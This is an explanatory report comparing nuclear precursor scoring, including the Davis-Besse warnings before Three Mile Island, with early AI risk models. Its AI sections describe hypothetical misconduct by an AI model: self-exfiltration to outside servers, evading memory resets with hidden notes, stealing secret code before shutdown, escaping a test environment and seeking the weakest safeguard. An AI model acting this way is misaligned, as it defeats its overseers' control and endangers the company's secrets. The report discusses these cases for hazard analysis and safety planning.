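Engineers can check many of the numbers in a risk model against experience. The *Reactor Safety Study* had so few plant records that it took pipe failure rates from places such as oil refineries. By 1982, US reactors had over 400 reactor-years of experience. In a briefing transcribed in the NRC's *Discussion of ORNL Report* (1982), Robert Bernero, who headed the agency's risk analysis division, told the commissioners that they could not wait for enough core melts to compile statistics, but that the staff could check whether initiating events were as frequent, and safety systems as reliable, as the models assumed.

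Some of the older study's assumptions were close to the precursor data. It assumed that a plant would lose offsite power 0.04 times a year, and the data gave 0.041. But small leaks of reactor coolant were about ten times as frequent as it had assumed, and Bernero said that newer models already used a higher figure. The auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies the steam generators when the main pumps stop, had failed the equivalent of 6.1 times in an estimated 5,624 demands. Its failure probability was therefore 1.1 × 10⁻³ per demand, about 30 times the older study's median.

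Even these checks involve judgement. The 6.1 comes from eight events, some of which counted as half a failure or less because the crew could have corrected them. INPO's estimate for the same system was about a fifth of that. An industry average can also be a poor guide to any one plant, since an NRC study of Westinghouse reactors had found that the estimated reliability of their auxiliary feedwater systems differed by up to a hundredfold.

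The model's overall result is much harder to test. If a plant's model gives a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, it would take about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the true figure is no higher. A fleet of 100 reactors would need 3,000 years. Nuclear models are therefore only partly validated. Experience supports many of the inputs, and reviewers can inspect the logic that joins them, but there are hardly any accidents to compare the final probability with. Even if the failure rate for every pump is accurate, the model could still be wrong because it omits an accident sequence or a common cause of several failures.

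Precursors can reveal accident sequences that are missing from a plant's risk model. In May 1979 the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey lost feedwater while the inlet valves of its recirculation pumps were closed. Basin and colleagues note that the plant's own unpublished risk assessment did not include the event. But precursors can only reveal sequences that have at least begun, and only if someone recognises them. When the original team rechecked a tenth of the event reports, they found four precursors they had missed, and estimated that they had caught about 83% of the total. If so, there were about 35 more in the files.

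The models can also omit known hazards. In July 2024, most of the NRC's plant models still left out internal fires and floods, although the Browns Ferry fire received one of the two highest scores the program has ever given. The omission matters when analysts score a broken pump, because losing the pump is most dangerous in a fire that would also disable the alternatives. For these hazards, the NRC tells analysts to consult other studies, some of which date from the mid-1990s.

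### Davis-Besse and Rancho Seco in hindsight

One way to test the ranking is to check the score of the event that most resembled the Three Mile Island accident. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators cut back the flow of emergency cooling water too early. Both things happened again at Three Mile Island eighteen months later. On the NRC's current list of significant precursors, the Davis-Besse event has a score of 10⁻³, the lowest that qualifies. Rancho Seco's score is 3 × 10⁻¹, 300 times higher.

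The program began only after Three Mile Island, so Davis-Besse's low score did not cause anyone to overlook the warning. The score does suggest that if the program had existed earlier, Davis-Besse would have been on the list, but anyone working down from the top would have reached Rancho Seco and many other events first.

The NRC reviewer who objected to the weighting of Three Mile Island also raised this case with the ACRS subcommittee. Minarick replied that the plant's event report had too little information about the reduced injection of water. So the analysts lacked the detail that made the event a precursor to Three Mile Island, and a better risk model would not have supplied it.

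A low score could also have been right for Davis-Besse on that day. The NRC's method estimates how close one plant came to core damage in the conditions it was in. A reactor at low power has less heat to remove, so its crew has more time to notice a mistake. The same mistake could be far more dangerous at full power in another plant with the same kind of valve and similarly trained operators, but the first plant's score does not include that danger.

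The accident also does not prove that Rancho Seco's score was too high. Another plant, Crystal River in Florida, lost power to the same kind of instruments in February 1980, and the NRC lists that event as a significant precursor too. INPO's rescoring, which cut Rancho Seco's figure by a factor of about 700, is a better reason to doubt the score. One accident is too little evidence to judge the whole ranking, and with dozens of precursors on record, the next accident could easily resemble one from the lower half. Staff who use the scores to choose which events to warn other plants about therefore need to ask separately how many plants share the fault and whether the operators there would recognise it.

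## Scoring AI events without a tested risk model

The NRC can score a failed diesel generator because it already has a model of the plant. Nobody has an equally complete model of how an AI system could contribute to a disaster. Researchers have started to build some, partly because regulators now ask for them. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act tells developers of the most advanced systems to use "state of the art" risk modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define the term and that there is no consensus on its meaning.

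### What the nuclear score depends on

Precursor scoring suits reactors because they meet, at least roughly, seven conditions that AI falls short on. Reactor analysts score every event against the same end state, have a fairly complete list of the paths to it, and have failure data for most of the steps. They know which failures tend to occur together. Many similar plants are running, their designs change slowly, and the equipment does not act to defeat the safeguards.

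Core damage is a physical condition of the reactor, so analysts can stop there and need not predict how many people a release of radiation would harm. AI has no agreed equivalent. The nearest may be the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, a California law. Jackson and colleagues note that it uses outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But those outcomes also depend on luck and on how hospitals and police respond. A workable end state would probably have to come earlier, such as when an attacker gains control of a power company's network, and AI would need several such end states.

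Listing the possible paths to an accident is a bigger problem. Nuclear models miss some accident sequences, but a reactor has a finite number of pumps, pipes and power supplies. People can use a general-purpose AI system for things its developer never considered. Participants in the 22-expert workshop behind *Open Problems* suggested that many current methods therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound may be enough for comparing safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe.

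Failure data are scarce because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide attacks. Even commonly reported quantities are uncertain. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites security companies whose figures for the average ransom payment in 2024 and early 2025 range from about $550,000 to $2.7 million.

Dependence between steps matters more than in a power plant, because one AI system may help an attacker with every step. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Five steps have ten pairs that could be related, and ten steps have 45. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume the steps are independent.

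Dozens of similar reactors have been in service for decades, so a failure at one plant is evidence about the others, and old data stay useful. An AI developer may run thousands of copies of a model, but the copies share the same flaws, so they provide much less independent evidence than thousands of machines would. The developer may also replace the model within months. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares the analyst's task to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation."

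Finally, attackers adapt. The ransomware group Cl0p used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, but now increasingly just steals them. A risk model that treats encryption as a necessary step would miss those attacks, and a fix that blocked encryption would not stop them. If an AI system were trying to evade its safeguards, it could also look for the weakest one.

These differences weaken the case for borrowing the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It argues that the success of safety cases in other industries is a reason to use them for AI only if the techniques behind that success carry over.

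### A score too uncertain to rank events

Suppose that a misuse path has four steps. A user gets round an AI model's safeguards, obtains a workable plan, acquires the materials and carries out the attack without being caught. Analysts know only that each step, if the earlier ones succeed, has a probability between 0.1 and 0.6. The probability of the whole path then lies between

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

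and

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

The upper figure is about 1,300 times the lower one. The NRC's categories are a factor of ten apart, so this range would cover about three of them.

The uncertainty in the result depends on whether the errors in the four probabilities are related. If the errors are independent, all four probabilities are unlikely to be at the same extreme. In that case, if every value in each range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of results run from about 0.0007 to 0.02, a factor of 30. But if analysts have underestimated how helpful the AI is, they have probably underestimated several steps at once. If the errors move together completely, the middle 90% of results span a factor of more than 600.

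In a real event on this path, the police might stop a user who has completed two steps. The chance that the remaining steps would have followed is between 0.01 and 0.36. If a user completes only one step on a different path with equally uncertain steps, the range is 0.001 to 0.22. The scores can't rank these two events, even though the first looks more serious, because it could have been 360 times as likely as the second to end in harm or about 20 times less likely. If both events were on the same path, the one that got further would always rank higher, but an analyst could see that without calculating any probabilities.

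### The models so far

Wisakanto and colleagues deal with the lack of data by replacing exact probabilities with broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers do when they estimate the reliability of a power grid from its generators and transformers. Assessors instead work through four categories: the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its "affordances" (what its tools and connections allow it to do) and the areas of society it could affect. They trace how each could lead to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. They then choose bands for likelihood and severity using reference examples, record their assumptions, and combine the results in a report card.

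Working through the categories should help assessors notice hazards they would miss if they began with a few familiar scenarios. The bands also avoid false precision, but they don't supply the missing information, and two assessors could reasonably put the same risk in different bands.

The research organisation SaferAI and its partners have tried to quantify AI risk. An early pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), divided one cyberattack scenario into six components: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probabilities of success at three successive steps, and the damage from a successful attack. Multiplying these gives an expected annual loss.

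Murray and colleagues extended this approach to nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. One of the models covers ransomware attacks on businesses with 75 to 250 employees by criminal groups of about ten people. These are some of its inputs for a world without useful AI assistance:

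| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of running malicious code on the victim's systems | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Victim's recovery cost | $0.3 million | $0.65 million | $1.5 million |

The team puts the chance that a whole attack succeeds at 6.4%. Multiplying the most likely values gives about 130 successful attacks a year and roughly $100 million in losses, including ransom payments. The team itself draws values repeatedly from a distribution for each input, which preserves the uncertainty. The first two rows alone give a range of 75 to 20,000 attempts a year.

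The figure of ten groups shows how much of this is judgement. The team started with 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by larger operations. That number depends on guesses about the size of eight such operations. The team then assumed that about a third of the affiliates were groups of the right size, that 40% of those attacked businesses of this kind, and that 40% of those attackers both encrypted and stole data. It chose the last figure from several conflicting ones because it was the most directly usable. Finally, it kept only the 29% that break in through software vulnerabilities.

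To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts how each input would change if attackers had a system that could solve a particular test task. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking competition problems, and BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities. Each expert made about 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and revised them. This took so long that the human experts covered only the ransomware risk model described above. For the other eight risk models, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the results.

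On the ransomware model, the human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, differing by 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human estimate of how much AI increased the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. Neither group had real outcomes to check its estimates against, so we can't tell which was closer to the truth.

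In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI available in late 2025 than without AI. It was lower for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off some of the high values and lowered the average. The apparent reduction in risk may therefore come partly from how the team obtained its estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

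These models are meant to estimate annual losses rather than score individual events. An analyst could use one to score an attack that stopped partway by treating the completed steps as certain, as the NRC does. But the models simplify the links between steps, so they can't in general give the probability that one tactic succeeds given that another has. They also count each tactic as a complete success or failure, although a near miss may be neither.

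In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed another design, based on a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. It would estimate whether a cyber threat had crossed a threshold that should trigger a response, such as pausing deployment. The network includes defences, but in its standard form it cannot represent attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other. It can also require many estimates, because a yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of their values.

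### Precursory capabilities

Abilities can also be precursors. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) defines precursory capabilities as smaller components that an AI model needs before it can have a high-impact capability. They are "but for" skills, meaning that a certain action would be impossible without them. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, arranges them in a "zoning taxonomy" that runs from basic skills to unacceptable risk. It wants developers to report each one to government AI safety institutes as soon as they find it, before releasing the model, and to use these capabilities as triggers for safety measures.

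Suppose the concern is that a model could copy itself to an outside server and keep running there. It would have to find the files that define it, get them past the company's network controls and obtain computing power elsewhere. If it can't do one of these steps and nobody does it for the model, the escape will fail. But a model that can do one step may still be far from managing the others.

This approach assumes a causal model in which every skill is necessary and the skills appear in a known order. The absence of a necessary skill is reassuring, but its presence may be only weak evidence of danger. A model must be able to read before it can help design a pathogen, but harmless models can read too. A useful warning sign is a skill that models rarely have until they are close to the dangerous capability. Finding such skills requires records of how abilities developed in many earlier models.

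Murray and colleagues ranked their test tasks by difficulty but noted that different AI models may not pass them in the same order. A model could therefore acquire an "advanced" skill while still lacking a basic one. It might also make up for a missing skill by using a tool, another AI model or a person. Testing the whole system with its tools would catch some of these workarounds. A forecast would also need an estimate of how long a model will take to move from one zone to the next, which the zones don't provide.

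### What a rough model can still show

A rough model can help with decisions that don't depend on the total probability. When every step of a path has to succeed, halving the probability of any step halves the probability of the whole path. A safeguard that cuts one step's probability by 80% therefore reduces the risk more than one that cuts another's by 50%, whether the total is 0.0001 or 0.13. Jackson and colleagues argue that two models may give very different figures for annual damage but still identify the same safeguards as most helpful, and that this agreement may matter more than accuracy.

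Analysts can also use a rough model to decide which evidence to collect next. Suppose their best guess is 0.1 for acquiring the materials and 0.5 for each of three other steps in the invented misuse path, but any of these values could be as high as 0.6. If the value for acquiring the materials is 0.6, the total is six times higher than the analysts thought. Raising one of the other steps to 0.6 would add only 20%. The best place to start is therefore a study of whether AI makes the materials easier to obtain. The simulated experts identified a similar constraint in attacks on large infrastructure. They judged that AI could not yet help meaningfully with sophisticated exploits, and that the risk would rise once it could.

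This is a good reason to build the models, but analysts need to know something about how the steps differ. If they know only that every step lies between 0.1 and 0.6, they can't use the model to identify which step is the constraint. In the nine cyber models, the four main factors (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so resolving one factor would have left much of the uncertainty. The simple comparison of safeguards also works only within a single path. To decide whether to spend money on preventing phishing or on protecting power stations, analysts need to estimate the total risk from each.

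Experiments can improve the estimates for particular steps. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing AI risk models with trials that measure how much AI helps novice hackers. Even with enough such trials, the models would be only partly validated, as nuclear risk models are.

### Indicators based on assumptions

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has proposed a way to choose leading indicators without estimating probabilities. A system is safe only if certain assumptions about its equipment, operators and surroundings are true, and accidents become more likely when one of them is wrong or stops being true. Engineers write down these assumptions and decide how to check each one. They treat a failed check as a warning even if nothing has gone wrong yet, and they agree in advance how to respond.

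One way to find the assumptions is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's method of hazard analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied it to an AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and has access to secret code. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, so other AI models and a human auditor check its work.

The analysis has four stages. First, the analyst lists the losses to avoid, such as theft of the code, and the hazards that could cause them, such as the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. The analyst then restates each hazard as a rule, in this case that the agent must not send sensitive data outside the company. Second, the analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. Third, the analyst considers what would happen if each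 command were missing, wrong, badly timed or in force for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause these failures.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can reveal dangers that don't involve a broken component. In Mylius's scenario, a company resets an AI agent's memory so that it can't carry information from one task to the next. He found that the agent might get round this by hiding notes in files it is allowed to use. He concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, although a single scenario can't show how often that happens.

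Another danger on his list is that the company's security team shuts the agent down too late after an attempted theft. Safety therefore depends on the assumption that the team can act before the agent has sent out anything important. Suppose that the secret code fills 20 gigabytes and the network limits the agent to 10 megabytes a second, so that sending all of it would take about 33 minutes. The company could stage unannounced thefts, including at night, and use the time from the start of each one to the shutdown as an indicator. It might set a limit of 15 minutes and decide beforehand to restrict the agent's access if a drill took longer. If successive drills took 8, 12 and 17 minutes, the company would have a warning before any real theft.

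The company would also have to monitor the network limit. If someone raised it to 100 megabytes a second to speed up research, the agent could send everything in just over three minutes, and the assumption would fail even if the security team responded as quickly as before. Under either limit, the agent could send a short description of the company's most valuable algorithm in less than a second. No shutdown would be quick enough to stop that, so the company would need a safeguard that prevented the transfer from starting.

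A list of assumptions is also useful after a near miss that nobody can score. If an agent breaks out of its test environment, the assumption that the environment would contain it was false. Engineers can repair the environment and look for other systems that depend on the same assumption, without estimating how close the agent came to causing harm. But if several assumptions fail at once, the list doesn't show which failure is most urgent, and nobody will check an assumption that isn't on it.

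Risk models need similar lists because their figures also depend on assumptions that can go out of date. Workshop participants wanted modellers to record the evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it. They generally agreed that important changes, such as a new kind of attack or the release of a much more capable AI model, should prompt an update without waiting for the next scheduled review.

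## Warnings at Davis-Besse from 1977 to 2002

The 1977 event at Davis-Besse followed almost the same course as the later accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but it did not damage the core. Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox, which designed both reactors, recognised the operators' mistake and drafted instructions to prevent it, but the company did not send them out until after the accident. Rogovin and Frampton's *Three Mile Island* (1980), the report of a special inquiry for the NRC, is the main source for the history of this warning. Davis-Besse had another close call in 2002, when workers found a cavity in the lid of the reactor.

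### A gauge that rose while the reactor lost water

In reactors of this type, pumps push water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. The water gives up its heat in steam generators, which need a steady supply of feedwater. A tank attached to the loop, called the pressurizer, holds a cushion of steam above some of the water. If the pressure gets too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens.

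The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer. This works while the rest of the loop is full of liquid. But if the pressure falls far enough, water elsewhere in the loop boils, and the steam pushes liquid up into the pressurizer. The gauge reading then rises even though the reactor is losing water.

On the evening of 24 September 1977, Davis-Besse was running at 9% of full power. A false signal cut off the feedwater to one steam generator, and just over a minute later the control system cut off the main supply to the other. One of the two backup pumps failed to reach full speed. The pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as it should have. But its control circuit was missing a relay, so the valve opened and closed rapidly and then stuck open. The operators shut down the reactor by hand.

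About three minutes into the event, the pressure had dropped to 1,600 pounds per square inch (psi), and pumps automatically began injecting water into the reactor. The pressurizer level recovered, and at about six minutes the operators stopped the pumps. One of the plant's emergency procedures required them to throttle the injection to maintain the level, but stopping the pumps went against another procedure, which required them to keep the pressure high enough to prevent boiling. The water began to boil a minute and a half after the pumps stopped. By nine minutes, the level was off the top of the scale and the pressure was down to 900 psi, a combination the operators found very confusing.

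The operators had several clues that the valve was stuck open, but an indicator in the control room wrongly showed that it was shut. A safety disc had burst on the tank that collected the valve's discharge, but they thought the valve had just stayed open a little longer than normal. A computer was recording the temperature at the valve's outlet, but the alarm printer had fallen too far behind to be useful. After about 22 minutes, one operator concluded from an alarm for high pressure in the containment building that the reactor was leaking, and he closed a second valve to isolate the first. The steam in the loop collapsed, the pressurizer level fell, and the operators restarted the injection pumps.

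The plant was stable within about an hour. Rogovin and Frampton attribute the good outcome to the operators, who found the valve in time, and to the reactor's low power and very short operating history. The core had produced only as much energy as in one day at full power, so it gave off little heat after shutdown.

### What the investigators missed

Staff from Toledo Edison (the plant's owner), Babcock and Wilcox, and two NRC offices investigated, mostly to find out which equipment had failed. The NRC's project manager for the plant plotted the data and saw that steam had pushed up the pressurizer level, but he did not consider this significant. He thought the inspection office was responsible for judging the operators' actions. The lead inspector did not realise that steam had raised the level, so he thought the operators were right to stop the pumps. He also concluded that the event had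 no lessons for other plants, because their relief valves came from a different manufacturer.

One NRC office did ask another, in a note dated 20 October 1977, for an explanation of the operators' decision to stop injection because of the pressurizer level. The official it was addressed to could not remember receiving it, and Rogovin and Frampton found no copy in the regional office that was running the investigation. At a briefing earlier that month, Jesse Ebersole, a member of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had asked whether anyone would work out what the same event would have done at full power. An NRC official replied that the plant was unlikely to be in that position at full power.

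Toledo Edison interviewed the operators two or three weeks after the event. At least one said his training had not prepared him for a leak in which the pressurizer water level rose. This was the most useful lesson for other plants, but the company does not appear to have acted on it.

### Kelly's and Dunn's memos

Babcock and Wilcox sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to Davis-Besse for two days. He then briefed about 30 colleagues at the company's offices in Virginia. He had brought back six concerns, including damage to the fuel and pumps, but the operators' decision to stop injection was not among them. After the briefing, Bert Dunn, who managed the group that analysed emergency cooling, told Kelly that stopping injection could have damaged the core under other conditions.

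Kelly took this up formally only after a second event at the plant, on 23 October, when operators prevented injection from starting. The company's simulator instructors told him that they taught operators to check temperature and pressure as well as the pressurizer level, and that they could not understand why the Davis-Besse crew had not done so. On 1 November Kelly sent seven people a memo that proposed written guidance for customers and asked the recipients for their thoughts. He testified that none of the seven gave him any, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island's *Transcript of Proceedings* (1979).

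The only reply came from Frank Walters, in the department that dealt with customers. Walters wrote that the operators had acted correctly given their training. He worried that letting injection continue might fill the whole system with water, including the steam space in the pressurizer, and damage the safety valves. But he mistakenly thought Kelly was referring to the second time the operators stopped the pumps, when the leak was over and the plant was stable.

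Kelly asked Dunn to write a stronger memo. On 9 February, Dunn wrote to the company's licensing manager in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978). He warned that it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the event would have uncovered the core in a reactor at full power with a normal operating history. He set out conditions that should be met before operators stopped injection and asked for prompt correction.

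The licensing manager passed the memo to the customer department, which again gave it to Walters. One of Walters's staff agreed on simpler wording with Dunn, who recorded it in a second memo on 16 February. Under this wording, operators could stop injection once the water was more than 50°F below its boiling point and the pumps had been running for some minimum time. Kelly and Dunn both thought this settled the matter and the guidance would go out.

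Walters thought they had settled only the wording. He asked the same staff member to discuss the danger of overfilling with Dunn, but other work took priority and the two never met. In August the customer department wrote to Bruce Karrasch, Kelly's manager, with two technical questions about overfilling and a request to decide how operators should use the injection system. Karrasch noticed only the questions. In a brief conversation in early 1979, he told the manager who had signed the request that he didn't think there was a problem. The manager later realised that this could mean either that the new guidance was safe to issue or that Dunn's concern was unfounded. He was still trying to reach Karrasch when the accident happened.

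### Michelson's report and a question nobody answered

Carl Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), studied the problem theoretically. The TVA had ordered reactors from Babcock and Wilcox, and he was analyzing very small leaks in them. His handwritten draft of September 1977 included a brief note that water in the pressurizer did not prove the core was covered. In a longer version, finished in January 1978, he warned that a full pressurizer might lead an operator to stop the injection pumps. The TVA sent this version to Babcock and Wilcox in April.

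The company's reviewer, Robert Jones, put it aside for more urgent work and replied in January 1979. He agreed that the pressurizer level was not a reliable guide by itself, but he was not particularly worried because he believed the company had already sent operators new guidance in response to Kelly's and Dunn's memos. Nobody had acted on either warning, but his belief that the first had been dealt with made the second seem less urgent.

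Michelson had also given his first draft to Ebersole, an old friend, who passed it informally to a supervisor at the NRC. The supervisor skimmed it and found nothing new. Ebersole then used the draft to write questions for a company applying to build a plant at Pebble Springs in Oregon. One question was how the operator would interpret the pressurizer level.

Dunn wrote the reply to that question in November 1977. He described how the reactor would behave after a small leak but did not mention the pressurizer. He later testified that he had not connected Ebersole's question with his own concern about the Davis-Besse operators. The NRC's staff did not notice the omission. Ebersole did, and he raised the point again at a meeting in January 1978, where he heard that operator training would cover it. He objected that the training simulator would not reproduce the event accurately, and the meeting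 moved on without anyone disagreeing.

Davis-Besse itself did change its instructions. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, reviewed the 1977 event in the summer of 1978 and concluded that the operators should not have stopped injection. In November the plant told them to make sure first that no valve on the pressurizer was stuck open. Rogovin and Frampton found no evidence that anyone involved proposed sending the new instruction to other plants. (The industry founded INPO after the accident partly to share lessons of this kind.)

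### What happened again at Three Mile Island

The accident on 28 March 1979 also began with a loss of feedwater. The main differences were the reactor's power and how long the leak lasted.

| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Power beforehand | 9% | Near full power |
| Feedwater | Main supply lost; one backup pump working | Main and backup supplies lost |
| Relief valve | Stuck open | Stuck open |
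| Emergency injection | Operators stopped it | Operators stopped or reduced it |
| Time until operators isolated the valve | About 20 minutes | About 2 hours |
| Core | Undamaged | Severely damaged |

Within about a day of the accident, Dunn took his two memos out of his files. He said in a deposition to the President's Commission (1979) that the NRC sent plants much the same guidance within about a week. The technical work had therefore been nearly complete for more than a year.

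Better guidance might not have prevented the accident. Rogovin and Frampton concluded that it would have prevented the extensive core damage if the operators had followed it. But the operators had ignored many other signs that they were making a mistake, and might have ignored this guidance too. Denton (1980), who headed the NRC's reactor regulation office, was more optimistic in *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*. He thought that his staff would have acted on a warning as explicit as Dunn's, and that a year would have been long enough to make a difference. But he was judging his own office after the accident, and admitted that it had paid little attention to operating procedures before then.

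### The plant in 1985 and 2002

Davis-Besse lost its feedwater again on 9 June 1985, this time at 90% power. According to the NRC, an operator error also cut off the emergency feedwater to both steam generators, and the relief valve failed to close properly after its third opening. The crew isolated the valve, restored the feedwater and used an injection pump. The event scored 10⁻². The operators dealt with the stuck valve, which the crew at Three Mile Island had failed to do, but a different mistake had helped create the emergency.

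The 2002 case involved slow damage. Control rods enter this kind of reactor through metal nozzles in its lid, or head. Cooling water that leaks through a cracked nozzle contains boric acid, which can corrode the steel head. Workers found a cracked nozzle at the Bugey plant in France in 1991. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around nozzles. These were more serious because they could make a nozzle break off and leave a hole.

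The NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of 2001. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refuelling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant sooner, but the agency accepted a compromise date of 16 February. There had been signs of a leak inside the plant for years. Boric acid had built up on the reactor head, and fine rust particles had repeatedly clogged the filters of radiation monitors. After the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten a cavity through about six inches of steel, leaving only the thin stainless steel lining to hold back the cooling water.

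The NRC scored the condition of the plant at 6 × 10⁻³. That score covers the cavity, the nozzle cracks, a drain that debris might have blocked during an accident, and possible damage to the injection pumps, so it doesn't measure the danger from the cavity alone. Workers found these problems on different dates, and the NRC could not have used the score to decide when the plant should shut down because the calculation depended on damage that nobody had yet discovered. Before the shutdown, the agency needed an estimate of how likely Davis-Besse was to have the same cracks as Oconee, or worse damage.

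### Why the warnings did not lead to action

Nobody at Babcock and Wilcox was responsible for making sure the new guidance reached the operators. Kelly and Dunn thought the customer department was sending it, while the customer department was waiting for Karrasch. Dunn had also spoken to his superior, who agreed with him but left the follow-up to Dunn. Dunn was prepared to use the company's formal procedure for reporting safety concerns until he came to believe that his informal memo had worked. Rogovin and Frampton found no deliberate attempt to suppress the warning. They doubted that more paperwork would help, since it could bury important information, and recommended an NRC office with the power to require changes.

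People who gave a warning also had to prove that it mattered. Denton wrote that his staff would have treated a report from Babcock and Wilcox or a plant's owner as urgent, but would have given the same information much lower priority if neither had endorsed it. An earlier draft of his memo concluded that the staff would then have worked too slowly to prevent or greatly reduce the damage. This practice made the NRC depend on the companies with the most to lose from a costly correction, though it might be a sensible way to handle a large number of claims. In 2001 the agency faced a similar question of proof, because the best evidence of dangerous cracks came from other plants.

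Production pressure is clearest in 2001, when the owner wanted the inspection to coincide with refuelling. There is less evidence of it in the earlier case. Kelly thought Toledo Edison mainly wanted a list of tasks to finish before restarting the plant, and Babcock and Wilcox prioritised work needed for licensing and construction deadlines. Several people said they had been too busy with more important work to deal with the warnings. Rogovin and Frampton could not tell whether this was a real reason or an excuse.

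People may also treat a near miss as a success. In experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, participants rated a space mission manager about as highly when luck had saved the mission as when nothing had gone wrong, and lower when the same decisions ended in failure. In 1974, a relief valve stuck open at the Beznau plant in Switzerland and the pressurizer level rose. The operators isolated the valve within two or three minutes. The plant's designer, Westinghouse, reacted similarly to the participants, concluding that the protection systems had worked properly. The report did not reach US regulators until after Three Mile Island.

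Repetition can make the problem worse. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term *normalisation of deviance* for how NASA came to accept damage to the space shuttle's booster seals before the 1986 *Challenger* accident. Engineers first saw the damage as a departure from the design, but as flights kept returning safely, they began to treat it as an acceptable risk. The boric acid at Davis-Besse fits this description fairly well, because workers saw the deposits year after year while the plant kept running. The 1977 warning fits it less well, because most people who handled it had misunderstood the event or thought someone else was dealing with it, rather than growing used to the danger.

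### How many other memos were there?

Rogovin and Frampton knew how the accident had happened and looked for earlier documents that described something similar. Engineers in 1978 had to pick those documents out from everything else on their desks. Babcock and Wilcox had received about 10,000 letters from the TVA about a single project, and about 2,000 of them, including Michelson's report, concerned plant safety.

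Nobody has counted how many of the other letters described a real problem, so we don't know the false-alarm rate. An engineer working 220 days a year would need about four and a half years to spend half a day on each of the 2,000 letters. A large company could manage that, but investigating each letter for two weeks would take about 90 years of one engineer's time. The company had to choose which letters to investigate, and it was bound to make some wrong choices.

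Even the warnings that now look prophetic were mostly about something other than what happened at Three Mile Island. Michelson's calculations concerned a different reactor design, and he testified that acting on his main concerns would not have made much difference there. Only his remarks about the pressurizer level applied directly. Creswell mainly worried that the level could fall too low, the opposite of what misled the operators. In January 1979 he asked the NRC to notify its licensing boards about this and other issues, and the notice went out the day after the accident.

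The slow response to Dunn's memo is harder to excuse on these grounds. Dunn was responsible for analysing emergency cooling, and he described something operators had just done in a real plant. They had interfered with injection again within a month. His remedy was a few lines in a procedure, so checking it would have taken little effort compared with the damage he feared. Walters had a reasonable objection, but the company could have resolved it much sooner. When Karrasch finally considered the objection, he saw no difficulty, based on work the company had done in 1978 for another purpose.

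A company could use these criteria to sort warnings without knowing which will prove right: whether the event has already happened, whether it has happened more than once, and whether the remedy is cheap. But anyone choosing the criteria today knows what happened at Three Mile Island, which may bias the choice. A fair test would apply them to old memos from many plants, including those that never had an accident, and count how many warnings would have qualified as urgent.

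## How INPO and WANO share operating experience

American utilities founded INPO in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, so that lessons from one plant, such as Davis-Besse's corrected instructions, would reach all the others. They also hoped to match the US Navy's excellent record with reactors. INPO's first chief executive, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*.

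INPO describes its current methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO. Members' dues provide most of its annual budget of about $110 million. It has about 375 staff, including engineers on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months.

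### From an event to a recommendation

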